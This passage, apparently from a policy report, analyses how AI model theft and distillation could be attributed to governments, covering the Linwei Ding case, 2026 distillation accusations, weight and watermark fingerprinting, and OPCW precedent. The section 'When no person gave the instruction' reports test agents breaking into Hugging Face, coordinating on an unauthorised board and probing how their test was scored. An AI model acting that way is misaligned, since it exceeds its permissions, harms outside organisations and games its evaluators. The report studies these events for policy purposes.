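Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform that included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". It also mentioned their "experience" with the platform, so it could describe know-how as easily as copied files.

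Google's systems logged file transfers, but the company overlooked the first year of Ding's uploads. It noticed a later one in December 2023, while he was in China. Ding told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was abroad. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

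These records were far better than anything investigators got from Kahuta. Nearly eight months after the main uploads had ended, they still identified the account, the files and the dates. Khan had advised his colleagues not to keep incriminating papers, whereas Ding could not erase Google's logs. The badge scans alone would have wrongly placed Ding in California, which shows the risk of relying on any single record.

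### What prosecutors had to prove about China

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, with one count of each for each of seven categories of secret. For theft, they had to show that he meant someone other than Google to profit. For economic espionage, the US Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) requires that the thief intend or know that the offence will benefit a "foreign government, foreign instrumentality, or foreign agent". Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft.

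A private company can be a foreign instrumentality. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction, includes any firm that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. An archived manual, the US Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, explains that Congress did not want a mechanical test. The test is whether the government directs the company's activities in practice, which it might do with only 10 per cent of the shares and might not do with a majority. This is easier to prove than the "effective control" that the International Court of Justice requires, because it concerns the company in general and not the particular theft.

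The benefit can also be strategic or reputational rather than financial. Ding argued that the espionage charges should fail because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in 2025 because the text of the law contains no such requirement, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). When the beneficiary is a business, however, the Justice Department's manual calls for evidence of government sponsorship or "coordinated intelligence activity". The comment on the Ninth Circuit's instruction uses similar language.

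Chhabria's reading fits the words of the statute better. Under that reading, a conviction would reveal little about the foreign government, since a thief could be guilty even if no official had ever heard of him.

Prosecutors had three theories of how Ding meant to help the Chinese state. Judge Chhabria thought one was strong enough for trial, based on an internal memo from December 2023 about Zhisuan's plan to market its services to government agencies and public universities. He was more doubtful about the other two, which relied on Ding's knowledge of China's AI policies and his wish to advance them. Ding had cited those policies in a presentation that went to possible investors, but a founder might well do that to raise money. The judge found it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the state and not just himself.

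### Why the espionage convictions fell

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he stole the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

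On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. Part of the problem was that prosecutors had presented the theft to the jury as the uploads of 2022 and 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June Chhabria said he could hardly infer what Ding intended in April from what Ding did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that Ding's plan dated from 2022, and that he had downloaded the same files to his laptop in December 2023. Chhabria replied that they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft.

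A better-drafted case might have solved the timing problem, but the judge also found the later evidence weak. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and he thought the evidence showed only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". A start-up can seek a public university as a customer for computing services without the university knowing or caring where the start-up's designs came from.

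On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also fined him $2,500, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), or $25,000, according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026).

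To convict Ding of espionage, prosecutors had to prove only what he intended or knew, and they failed. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the acquittal to their failure to prove that he was working for China, but the law did not require that. Proving that Beijing ordered the theft would have taken several further steps.

| Claim | What would support it | Result in Ding's case |
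|---|---|---|
| He took the files | Logs, and the files in his own account | Proved |
| He meant someone other than Google to profit | His job offer, his company and his pitch to investors | Proved |
| He intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state | Plans or contacts from the time of the theft | The jury accepted it; the judge overturned it |
| An official knew of the theft and let it continue | Messages to or from the official | The indictment does not allege it |
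| The government ordered the theft | An instruction, or a payment for those files | The indictment does not allege it |

A thief's intentions also may not show what a government did. An engineer might steal files out of patriotism for a government that never asked for them and would be embarrassed to receive them. Or an intelligence service could use a private company to recruit an engineer who believed he was only changing jobs. Prosecutors might then fail to convict him of espionage even though the state had directed the theft. Ding's acquittal therefore does not clear the Chinese government, although it leaves the case without public evidence against that government.

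The closest thing to official encouragement was a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, which Ding applied to in about December 2023. According to the US Department of Justice, such programmes offer salaries, research money and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. Ding wrote that his product would help China match international standards in computing power. An official who reads such an application may suspect that some of the knowledge belongs to an employer. But a general offer to engineers is not an instruction to steal, and Ding had taken most of the files long before he applied. "Tolerated" would be a fair description if the programme's officials knew about the files and welcomed him anyway, but nobody has shown that they knew.

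The case is also a reason to be cautious about official statements made before a trial or an appeal. The government's announcement about Ding held up for less than seven months. The FBI's statement that Greg Lui sold servers to the Chinese government has not yet been tested at trial.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China accusing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, of distilling American models. The memo described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and said OpenAI had detected new methods meant to get around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Eleven days later Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) said the three had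 generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Distillation can be legitimate, as Anthropic acknowledged, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic complained about false accounts, breaches of its terms of service and use from regions where it does not offer Claude. Terms of service are a contract between a company and its customers, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the laboratories stood accused of violating "corporate law". Breaking that contract may give the company a claim for damages, but it does not by itself make the customer's government responsible.

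The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. A provider will probably notice such a campaign only by comparing accounts, for example when many of them share payment details or internet addresses, or seem to be doing parts of the same job. Such evidence can show convincingly that one group ran the accounts, but identifying the group is harder because the names on the accounts are false and the operator may be a reseller or contractor working for someone else.

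Outsiders cannot easily check the identification, because the provider has the logs. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the laboratories they accused and would benefit if customers or governments avoided them. Still, a company takes a real risk when it publicly names three rivals, and several American companies have made similar complaints. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood listed Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. This makes it fairly likely that large-scale distillation from China happened. It supports each individual accusation less strongly, because what happened at Google does not show who was behind an account at Anthropic.

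Even a correct identification shows only that a laboratory collected answers. To show that it trained a model on them, investigators would need its training data or some trace in the finished model. Mahmood calls DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, the product of a distillation attack, and points to a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data, though "external" is a broad term. When the journal Nature had their work reviewed, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* (Gibney, 2025). They conceded that its underlying model had trained on web pages, which would have included text written by AI. That answer is plausible but also convenient, because it would explain many similarities without deliberate copying. It does not address the accounts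 that Anthropic described in February 2026.

The White House went further than the companies in an April 2026 memo by Michael Kratsios, its chief science adviser. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns and warned that these campaigns could produce models that seem to match American ones on some tests at a fraction of the cost. ASIS also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress they had detected activity that "originated from China". That phrase could mean that the internet connections came from China, that a Chinese company ran the accounts, or that the Chinese government ordered the company to do it. The companies' published evidence supports the first two claims, but neither their figures nor the reported parts of the memo identify an official who ordered or approved a campaign.

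China's government could have known about the campaigns by February 2026, because Anthropic had publicly named the laboratories and the method. By the standard applied to Pakistan after Musharraf's warning of 1999, it might be said to have tolerated campaigns that continued after that. But Chinese officials may see no duty to enforce an American company's contract, just as they may see none to stop chip smuggling.

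### Fingerprints in the weights

Model fingerprinting means testing whether one model derives from another. The most direct test compares their weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from similar text and give similar answers. If a thief trains a stolen model further, each weight usually changes only slightly, so the copy's weights still resemble the original's.

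*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained from separate random starting weights. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with published weights, the test correctly identified every pair that was not. It also gives the exact probability that two independent models would look as similar by chance, so investigators can set the rate of false alarms in advance.

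That guarantee depends on assumptions about how the models were built. Someone who wants to hide a theft can rearrange a model's internal units without changing its answers, which defeats a simple comparison. The researchers designed a second test that worked despite such rearrangement, and even after individual layers were retrained, but unlike the first, it didn't give an exact error rate.

Weight comparison has two other limits. Investigators need the suspect's weights, which a company that has stolen a model is unlikely to publish. Even an honest test would normally miss distillation, in which a laboratory trains a model from its own starting weights on answers copied from another model, possibly millions of them.

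### Fingerprints in the answers

If investigators can't see a suspect model's weights, they can compare its answers with the original model's. A developer can train its model to give odd, prearranged replies to a few secret questions, then ask the suspect model the same questions. Suppose there are 20 questions and an unrelated model would have a 1 per cent chance of matching each reply. Its chance of matching five or more would be less than one in 700,000, so five matches would be very strong evidence of copying.

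Further training can erase the replies. If only one of the 20 survives, the test is almost worthless, because an unrelated model would have about an 18 per cent chance of matching at least one. Finding no matches is also weak evidence of innocence if the suspect has trained the model heavily since acquiring it.

For distillation, a better method is to mark the model's answers. A watermarking system uses a secret key to divide possible words into two lists and makes the model choose slightly more often from one of them. Readers do not notice the bias, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the words from each list. A second model trained on enough of this text picks up a weaker form of the same bias.

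In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained models on instructions and answers, some of which came from a watermarked model, and then looked for traces of the watermark. With access to the suspect model's weights, they could detect these traces even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. A model that had never seen the watermarked text would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of showing so strong a signal. A second round of training on unmarked text weakened the signal but did not remove it.

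If half of all words are on the favoured list, a 100,000-word text from an unrelated model should contain about 50,000 favoured words, give or take about 160. If a distilled model's text contains 51,000, the excess is more than six times that margin, which is almost impossible by chance. If further training reduces the number to 50,250, the excess could easily be luck, and the investigator would need about a million words to be confident.

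The developer must have watermarked its answers before anyone copied them, so a watermark introduced today cannot settle an accusation about R1. Marked text can also spread innocently, because customers publish a model's answers and a company that collects web pages may train on them without opening an account with the developer. For the same reason, a Chinese model whose answers identify it as ChatGPT is not necessarily stolen or distilled.

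A fingerprint shows where a model came from, as particles of highly enriched uranium did for Iran's centrifuges. If a developer gives each customer or office a differently marked copy, the mark may also show whose copy leaked. It cannot show who there took the copy, or whether anyone told them to.

### Similar ability is weak evidence

Independent work is a common explanation when a rival's model suddenly matches the best American ones, though people often suspect theft. Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared models for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They found that models with published weights trail the leading closed ones by about four months on average, so a laboratory that catches up in that time is keeping to the usual pace.

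Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival stole a model, and the rival then matches the model within six months. If a thief would have a 95 per cent chance of matching it that quickly and an honest laboratory would have a 70 per cent chance, the probability of theft rises only to about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the increase would be small with any realistic numbers as long as honest laboratories usually catch up too.

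If the allegations of 2026 are right, distillation helped some open models keep up, and the four-month average gap might be longer without it. A short gap therefore neither proves copying nor rules it out. Shared peculiarities are better evidence of copying than shared ability. Two laboratories can independently build models that solve hard mathematics problems, since they read the same papers, hire from the same universities and use much of the same public text. Without copying, their models are much less likely to give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, unless both learned it from the same web page.

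### When no person gave the instruction

Everyone suspected of ordering or approving Khan's exports was human, but AI systems can now take harmful actions that nobody asked for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

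An agent with access to a company's systems might copy a model's weights to an outside computer in the same way. The access logs could look much like those from an insider theft, so investigators would also have to examine the agent's instructions and the record of its work, which companies can keep in far more detail than for a human employee. Without those records, a thief could tell an agent to take the weights and then claim that the agent had acted on its own. A company or government could make the same claim to protect the person who gave the order.

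## How could an AI agreement hold a government responsible without proof of an order?

A fingerprint can tie a stolen model to the laboratory that trained it, and sales records can tie a chip to its first buyer. An order leaves fewer traces, because often only the official who gave it and the person who received it know it exists, and a government can keep both away from investigators, as Pakistan did with Khan. An AI agreement that required proof of an order would rarely find any government responsible, so its members might choose a rule that requires less proof. The table compares four rules.

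| Rule | Evidence needed | What it encourages | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove direction | An order, a payment, or control of the person who leaked | Spoken orders and go-betweens | A government that hides the evidence escapes |
| Presume the state responsible for laboratories it owns or licenses | A trace to the laboratory, and its licence | Close supervision, but also concealment | It penalises states that thieves have robbed |
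| Judge the state by its precautions | Audits, access rules and logs from before the leak | Better security | An official can order a leak from a well-guarded laboratory |
| Judge the state by its response once told | The date of the warning, and what the government did next | Cooperation after a leak | The first leak costs little, and nobody can recall stolen weights |

### What each rule would have meant for Khan and Ding

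Requiring proof that a government directed a leak protects governments from false accusations, but few accusers could provide that proof. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, examined Russia's use of hackers outside its government and found that the threshold for attributing a proxy's behaviour to a state is "not easily met". A government that wants to leak a model therefore has good reason to give the order orally, through an intermediary, to someone it can later imprison.

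A state is already legally responsible for what its own personnel do, including soldiers who carry out cyber operations, even without proof of an order, according to CCDCOE's *State investigates and responds to cyber operations against private actors*, a legal analysis from a cyber defence centre in Estonia. That rule might cover a laboratory run by a defence ministry, but private companies own most of the leading AI models.

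A presumption would extend the same approach to private laboratories that a state licenses. If leaked weights matched a licensed laboratory's model, the government would be responsible unless it could show that its officials had no part in the leak. Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) made a similar argument about cyberattacks. He thought analysts spent too much effort finding the attacking machine, when policymakers often needed to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?" He proposed holding nations responsible for major attacks that came from their territory or that their citizens carried out.

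If an agreement presumed that states were responsible for leaks from their own territory, Pakistan would have had to answer for the used centrifuges from Kahuta no matter who had approved their export, but not for the parts made in Malaysia. In AI, Linwei Ding stole trade secrets from Google, so if the rule had covered trade secrets, the United States would have had to answer for a theft from an American company, while China, where he founded his own company, would not. Countries with the most valuable laboratories would carry most of the risk and might refuse to sign. A rival could also steal a model and publish it to get the victim penalized. The agreement would therefore also need to require the receiving state to investigate once it learns that a company on its territory may hold stolen weights.

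Judging a government by its precautions is fairer to victims of theft, because a capable intelligence service can sometimes steal from even a careful laboratory. Inspectors would ask whether one person acting alone could copy the weights and whether anyone would notice a terabyte leaving the network. They should also ask who checks the director, since KRL's guards reported to Khan. But a government that had ordered a leak could still pass, because good security doesn't stop an official who has the authority to bypass it. Some governments would also worry that an inspection would reveal their weaknesses to rivals.

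Judging a government by its response to a dated warning avoids much of the argument about what officials knew beforehand. Pakistan would get credit for detaining KRL staff after the warnings of late 2003, but none for refusing interviews. Khan's customers needed years of deliveries, so acting on the 1999 warning about North Korea could still have prevented much of the harm. A model's weights can leave in a single transfer, so a warning may come too late. The rule suits chip smuggling better, because a transit country that receives a warning can stop the next shipment.

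A sensible agreement would probably combine the four. The presumption would determine which government has to explain itself, the penalty would depend on that government's precautions and response, and the heaviest sanctions would still require proof that it directed the leak.

### Would strict responsibility reward concealment?

A government that expects a penalty for every leak has a reason to hide leaks. Suppose the penalty is 100 units, and others have a 30 per cent chance of discovering an unreported leak. The government faces a penalty of 100 if it reports the leak and an average of 30 if it stays silent, so it stays silent. A safe harbour, meaning a reduced penalty for prompt disclosure, can reverse this. If the penalty for a promptly reported leak is only 20, the government does better to report.

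Reporting a leak brings a lower expected penalty than hiding it when the reduced penalty, as a share of the full one, is smaller than the chance of discovery. That is hard to achieve for stolen weights, because a company that runs them only on its own machines may never be detected. If the full penalty is 100 and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the expected penalty for hiding the leak is only 10, so a reduced penalty of 20 is too high. The agreement would have to set the reduced penalty below 10, or raise the penalty for a hidden leak above 200.

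Generous terms would also let a careless laboratory escape with little punishment as long as its government reported promptly. A government could also order a leak, wait until the weights had arrived, and then report a theft. To qualify for protection, a government should have to report within days of discovering the leak, preserve the logs and make the people involved available for interview. It should lose that protection if evidence later shows that an official took part.

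The protection also has to cover whatever comes out in the interviews. Musharraf's pardon covered only what Khan had already admitted, which gave Khan a reason to stop talking. A government would stop talking for the same reason if every new fact increased its penalty.

With these conditions, a safe harbour mostly resolves the complaint that strict responsibility punishes victims of theft, because a state that was robbed usually has less to hide than one whose officials helped. It would do little to persuade a government that had approved the leak to disclose it, since that would lead investigators to its own officials.

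### Healey's ten levels

Healey also proposed a ten-level scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks, from a government that helps stop an attack to one that carries it out. The table groups these levels and matches each group to the nearest of the four degrees of involvement used for Khan's exports.

| Healey's levels | What the government does | Nearest degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: prohibited; prohibited but inadequately | Forbids the attack and helps to stop it, or tries and fails | Undetected, at least at first |
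| 3: ignored | Knows about the attack and does nothing | Tolerated |
| 4–6: encouraged; shaped; coordinated | Urges private attackers on, supports them or suggests details | Between approved and directed |
| 7: ordered | Tells private attackers to act for it | Directed |
| 8: rogue-conducted | Its own forces attack without its permission | Undetected, tolerated or approved |
| 9–10: executed; integrated | Its own forces attack under its control, alone or with private groups | Directed |

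Pakistan's official account of Khan as a state employee acting without permission would put him at roughly level 8. Healey places that level above level 7, in which a government orders private attackers to act. The Berlin technology policy institute interface counts everything from level 4 upwards as state-backed. By that measure, an undetected sale by the head of a state laboratory would be state-backed, but a private smuggler's sales that a government knowingly ignored would not be.

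This makes sense if the aim is to make governments control their own people, but not if it is to punish bad faith. The scale combines who carried out the act with what the government knew. An AI agreement would do better to record these separately, because a licensed private laboratory falls between a state's own forces and a private group.

### How chemical weapons investigators named a government

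Since 2020, a team at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, has repeatedly found Syrian government forces responsible for chemical attacks. Syria did not let the team into the country for most of that time.

Before the team existed, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but not who. A joint investigation with the United Nations did name culprits, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next spring, 65 states asked for a special session of the treaty's members (OPCW (2025)). In June 2018 the session, where no country has a veto, voted to have the OPCW identify perpetrators itself, by 82 votes to 24 according to Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*.

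According to the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019), the new team could investigate only incidents in Syria in which the Fact-Finding Mission had established that chemical weapons had been used or probably used, and which the earlier joint investigation had not resolved. There had been at least 39 incidents since April 2014, of which the joint investigation had attributed six. The team chose nine to start with. It looked for chemical markers that showed where the substance came from, markings on munitions, and the flight paths of aircraft. It also had to consider any information that Syria offered.

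The team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds" for the conclusion. The OPCW (2023) describes this as the usual standard for international fact-finding bodies. It is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal courts. Investigators test several scenarios against the evidence before settling on one. In July 2020 the OPCW's governing council discussed the team's first findings, on attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) notes that OPCW staff had never before formally accused a member state.

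In its fifth report, from January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. According to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*, the gas injured 35 people named in the report and affected dozens more. Investigators could blame the state without the pilot's written orders because the air force is part of the state. A model leak would be harder to attribute this way, because anyone with the right password can copy weights, with no military equipment to link the act to a state.

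Russia and Syria objected to the team from the beginning. Syria denied ever using chemical weapons, and Russia tried to delay the team after failing to prevent its creation (Al-Bab's *Political pressures expected as new team starts investigating chemical attacks in Syria*, 2019). Syria refused to admit the team's head, and both governments accused the OPCW of becoming "politicised" (Dawn's *New chemical weapons team starts work to find Syria culprits*).

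The charge has some basis, because a majority created the mandate over the objections of the accused government and its main ally, and the mandate covered only one country. But *Assad's chemical legacy*, published by Defence24, reports that the OPCW has also found the Islamic State group responsible for using sulphur mustard, so its investigators did not blame only Damascus. Setting up an investigative team for the AI agreement before anyone is under suspicion, with authority over every member, would weaken the objection. It would also save time, since the OPCW's team began work only about a year after the vote.

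Speed matters much more for AI. The Kafr Zeita report came more than nine years after the attack, and by January 2026 the team had identified the perpetrators in only seven cases. If openly available models continue to trail the best closed ones by about four months, a finding that slow would come long after a stolen model had lost most of its value.

The team cannot punish anyone. When it blamed Syria's air force again in 2023, the director-general, Fernando Arias, said it was "up to the international community to take action". Member states had suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, but President Bashar al-Assad still did not let the team in.

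The team gained access to Syria only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Mohammed Katoub, the new government's envoy to the OPCW, said in an interview with Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, *كتوب*, that the team had worked entirely from outside the country until then, and that his government has since helped it reach attack sites and important evidence. The Kafr Zeita finding is the first since Assad fell. It concerns a different attack, so it does not directly confirm the earlier findings, but the team again blamed Assad's forces once it had access.

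Syria's new government also provides the closest real example of a safe harbour. According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, the government corrected Syria's official declaration in June 2026, adding a production facility, two storage sites and hidden munitions, and regained the country's rights on 9 July. But it was disclosing its enemies' crimes, so this does not show that Assad would have confessed in return for the same terms.

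### What an AI panel would need

Investigators of an AI leak would need access to people and records. The agreement should list, before any leak, the positions this access covers, such as a laboratory's head of security and whoever controls its stored weights. The proposal *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the chemical weapons treaty already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety.

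Pakistan could reasonably say that Khan knew its weapons secrets, which gave it an excuse to refuse interviews with him. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes limiting interviews to a narrow scope agreed beforehand, which would weaken that excuse. The paper also raises the risk that colleagues may agree on a false story, although they may not be able to tell it convincingly. Investigators who question them separately and in person have some chance of noticing the lie, a chance the IAEA did not have with its written questions to Khan.

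Protected whistleblowers are the most likely source of evidence about an order, since somebody has to receive it or overhear it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum and creating reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Such a channel might have helped the young scientists at KRL, whose superiors attributed their warnings about Khan to jealousy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds that states could pay whistleblowers, but concedes that others may see this as paying people to betray their countries. Payment could also attract false accusations, so a panel should look for independent support before acting on an accusation.

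Access logs help only if they survive and nobody has edited them. A laboratory could keep its own logs but send the panel a cryptographic hash of them each day. A hash is a short code computed from the logs, and changing even one character of them would produce a different code. The panel would learn nothing about the contents from the hash, but after a leak it could check whether the logs it received were the originals. The hash would not expose a log that was false on the day the laboratory recorded it. The agreement should also require laboratories to keep logs for several years, since Google found Ding's main uploads months after he finished them.

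A standing technical panel could keep testing methods between cases and would not have to recruit experts during a dispute. It would still depend on governments for some of its best evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that national agencies should do the spying, because an international agency with that power would create new intelligence risks for its members. The draft treaty would set up a division to combine the agencies' findings, and every member would have to trust that division with its information. Governments might show such a panel intercepted messages that they would never publish, but the accused government could then complain that it could not answer secret evidence.

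Two ideas in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* could make it harder to establish later who was responsible for a leak. One is sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project. An engineer they catch might sincerely testify that a foreign government had hired him. The other is research into lie detection as an extra layer of screening. Existing methods are too unreliable for deciding whether a confession like Khan's is true.

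The panel should also grade its confidence in each finding separately. It might find it almost certain that the weights came from a particular laboratory, likely that a named engineer copied them, and unproven that any official knew. The consequences could depend on these grades, so that a government that lost control of a laboratory would not face the penalty for ordering a leak.

The provisions on insiders in the four AI proposals contain no rule for deciding whether someone who leaked a model acted for a government. They treat the insider mainly as a witness. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence sharing are ways to discover a violation, such as banned research or chips diverted from monitoring.

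### Has anyone used the US-China incident channel?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to contact each other about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI is "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's text is nearly the same, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither passage defines an incident or mentions attribution.

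On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a direct channel between the United States and China for reporting serious incidents, but did not say whether it was operating (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)). By late November neither government had publicly reported using it, and it is unclear whether it exists yet. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the week after Bessent's remarks, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent also reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but it appeared in no written statement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

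The channel may not even cover leaks. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "a stolen model" would count as an incident and who would sit at each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Stolen weights might do no visible harm for months. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other.

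The two governments could still use the channel to help with attribution by sending dated warnings. If one warned that a particular company was running stolen weights, the other could not easily claim later that it had not known, and its response could be judged from that date. The channel could also carry denials. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Logs showing the agents' instructions might provide that assurance, but a telephone call would not.

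### One leak under four rules

An invented case shows how much the choice of rule matters. A country called Norland licenses a laboratory, Halden. In March a researcher abroad finds a model whose weights match Halden's best system. Norland gives the panel Halden's logs, which show that an engineer's account was used to copy the weights in January, after someone used a supervisor's password to switch off an alarm. The engineer signs a confession that he acted alone, for money. Norland cites military secrets and refuses to let the panel question him or the supervisor.

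| Rule | Result for Norland | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prove direction | Not responsible | A message or payment that links an official to the engineer |
| Presume responsibility | Responsible | Interviews and records that support the confession |
| Judge precautions | Probably at fault, because one password could switch off the alarm | An audit showing that Halden met the agreed standard |
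| Judge the response | At fault for refusing interviews, if the agreement required them | Producing both witnesses |

The engineer may have told the truth, or a minister may have ordered the leak and promised him a short sentence. The evidence so far is the same either way, so the panel can't yet tell which happened, whatever rule it applies. But the rules give Norland different incentives. If the panel must prove direction, it has no case, and Norland gains nothing by producing the engineer. Norland also gains nothing under a rule about precautions, because its precautions are already on record. Under the presumption, or a rule about its response, an innocent Norland can improve its position by allowing the interviews, while a guilty one would risk exposure.

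How strongly a refusal suggests guilt also depends on the terms of the interview offer. In the earlier example about Khan, a refusal was weak evidence because an innocent government was almost as likely to refuse as a guilty one. Suppose the panel offers to meet the engineer in a neutral country and ask only who gave him the password, who paid him and whom he told. If this reduces an innocent government's chance of refusing from 80 to 20 per cent, while a guilty one's stays at 95, a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 50 to about 83 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they show why an agreement should remove good excuses for refusing in advance. Even 83 per cent is too uncertain to justify the penalty for ordering a leak, so the agreement should penalise Norland's refusal as a separate breach.

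A safe harbour would have helped only if Norland had acted earlier. If Halden noticed the copying in January, a report from Norland that week would have let other governments watch for the model before it appeared in March. If Halden noticed nothing until the researcher's discovery, the disclosure deadline should start then, and Norland could still qualify by producing the engineer and the supervisor.

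The panel would publish its findings, with a high confidence grade for the source of the weights and a lower one for the engineer's role, but it would make no finding on whether a minister was involved. A guilty government might willingly pay a single fine for refusing the interviews. It would work better to suspend Norland's licences to import chips and restore them when both witnesses appeared, much as Syria regained its rights after it began to cooperate. The suspension should also become stricter over time, because otherwise Norland could wait for the engineer to die, as Pakistan could with Khan.
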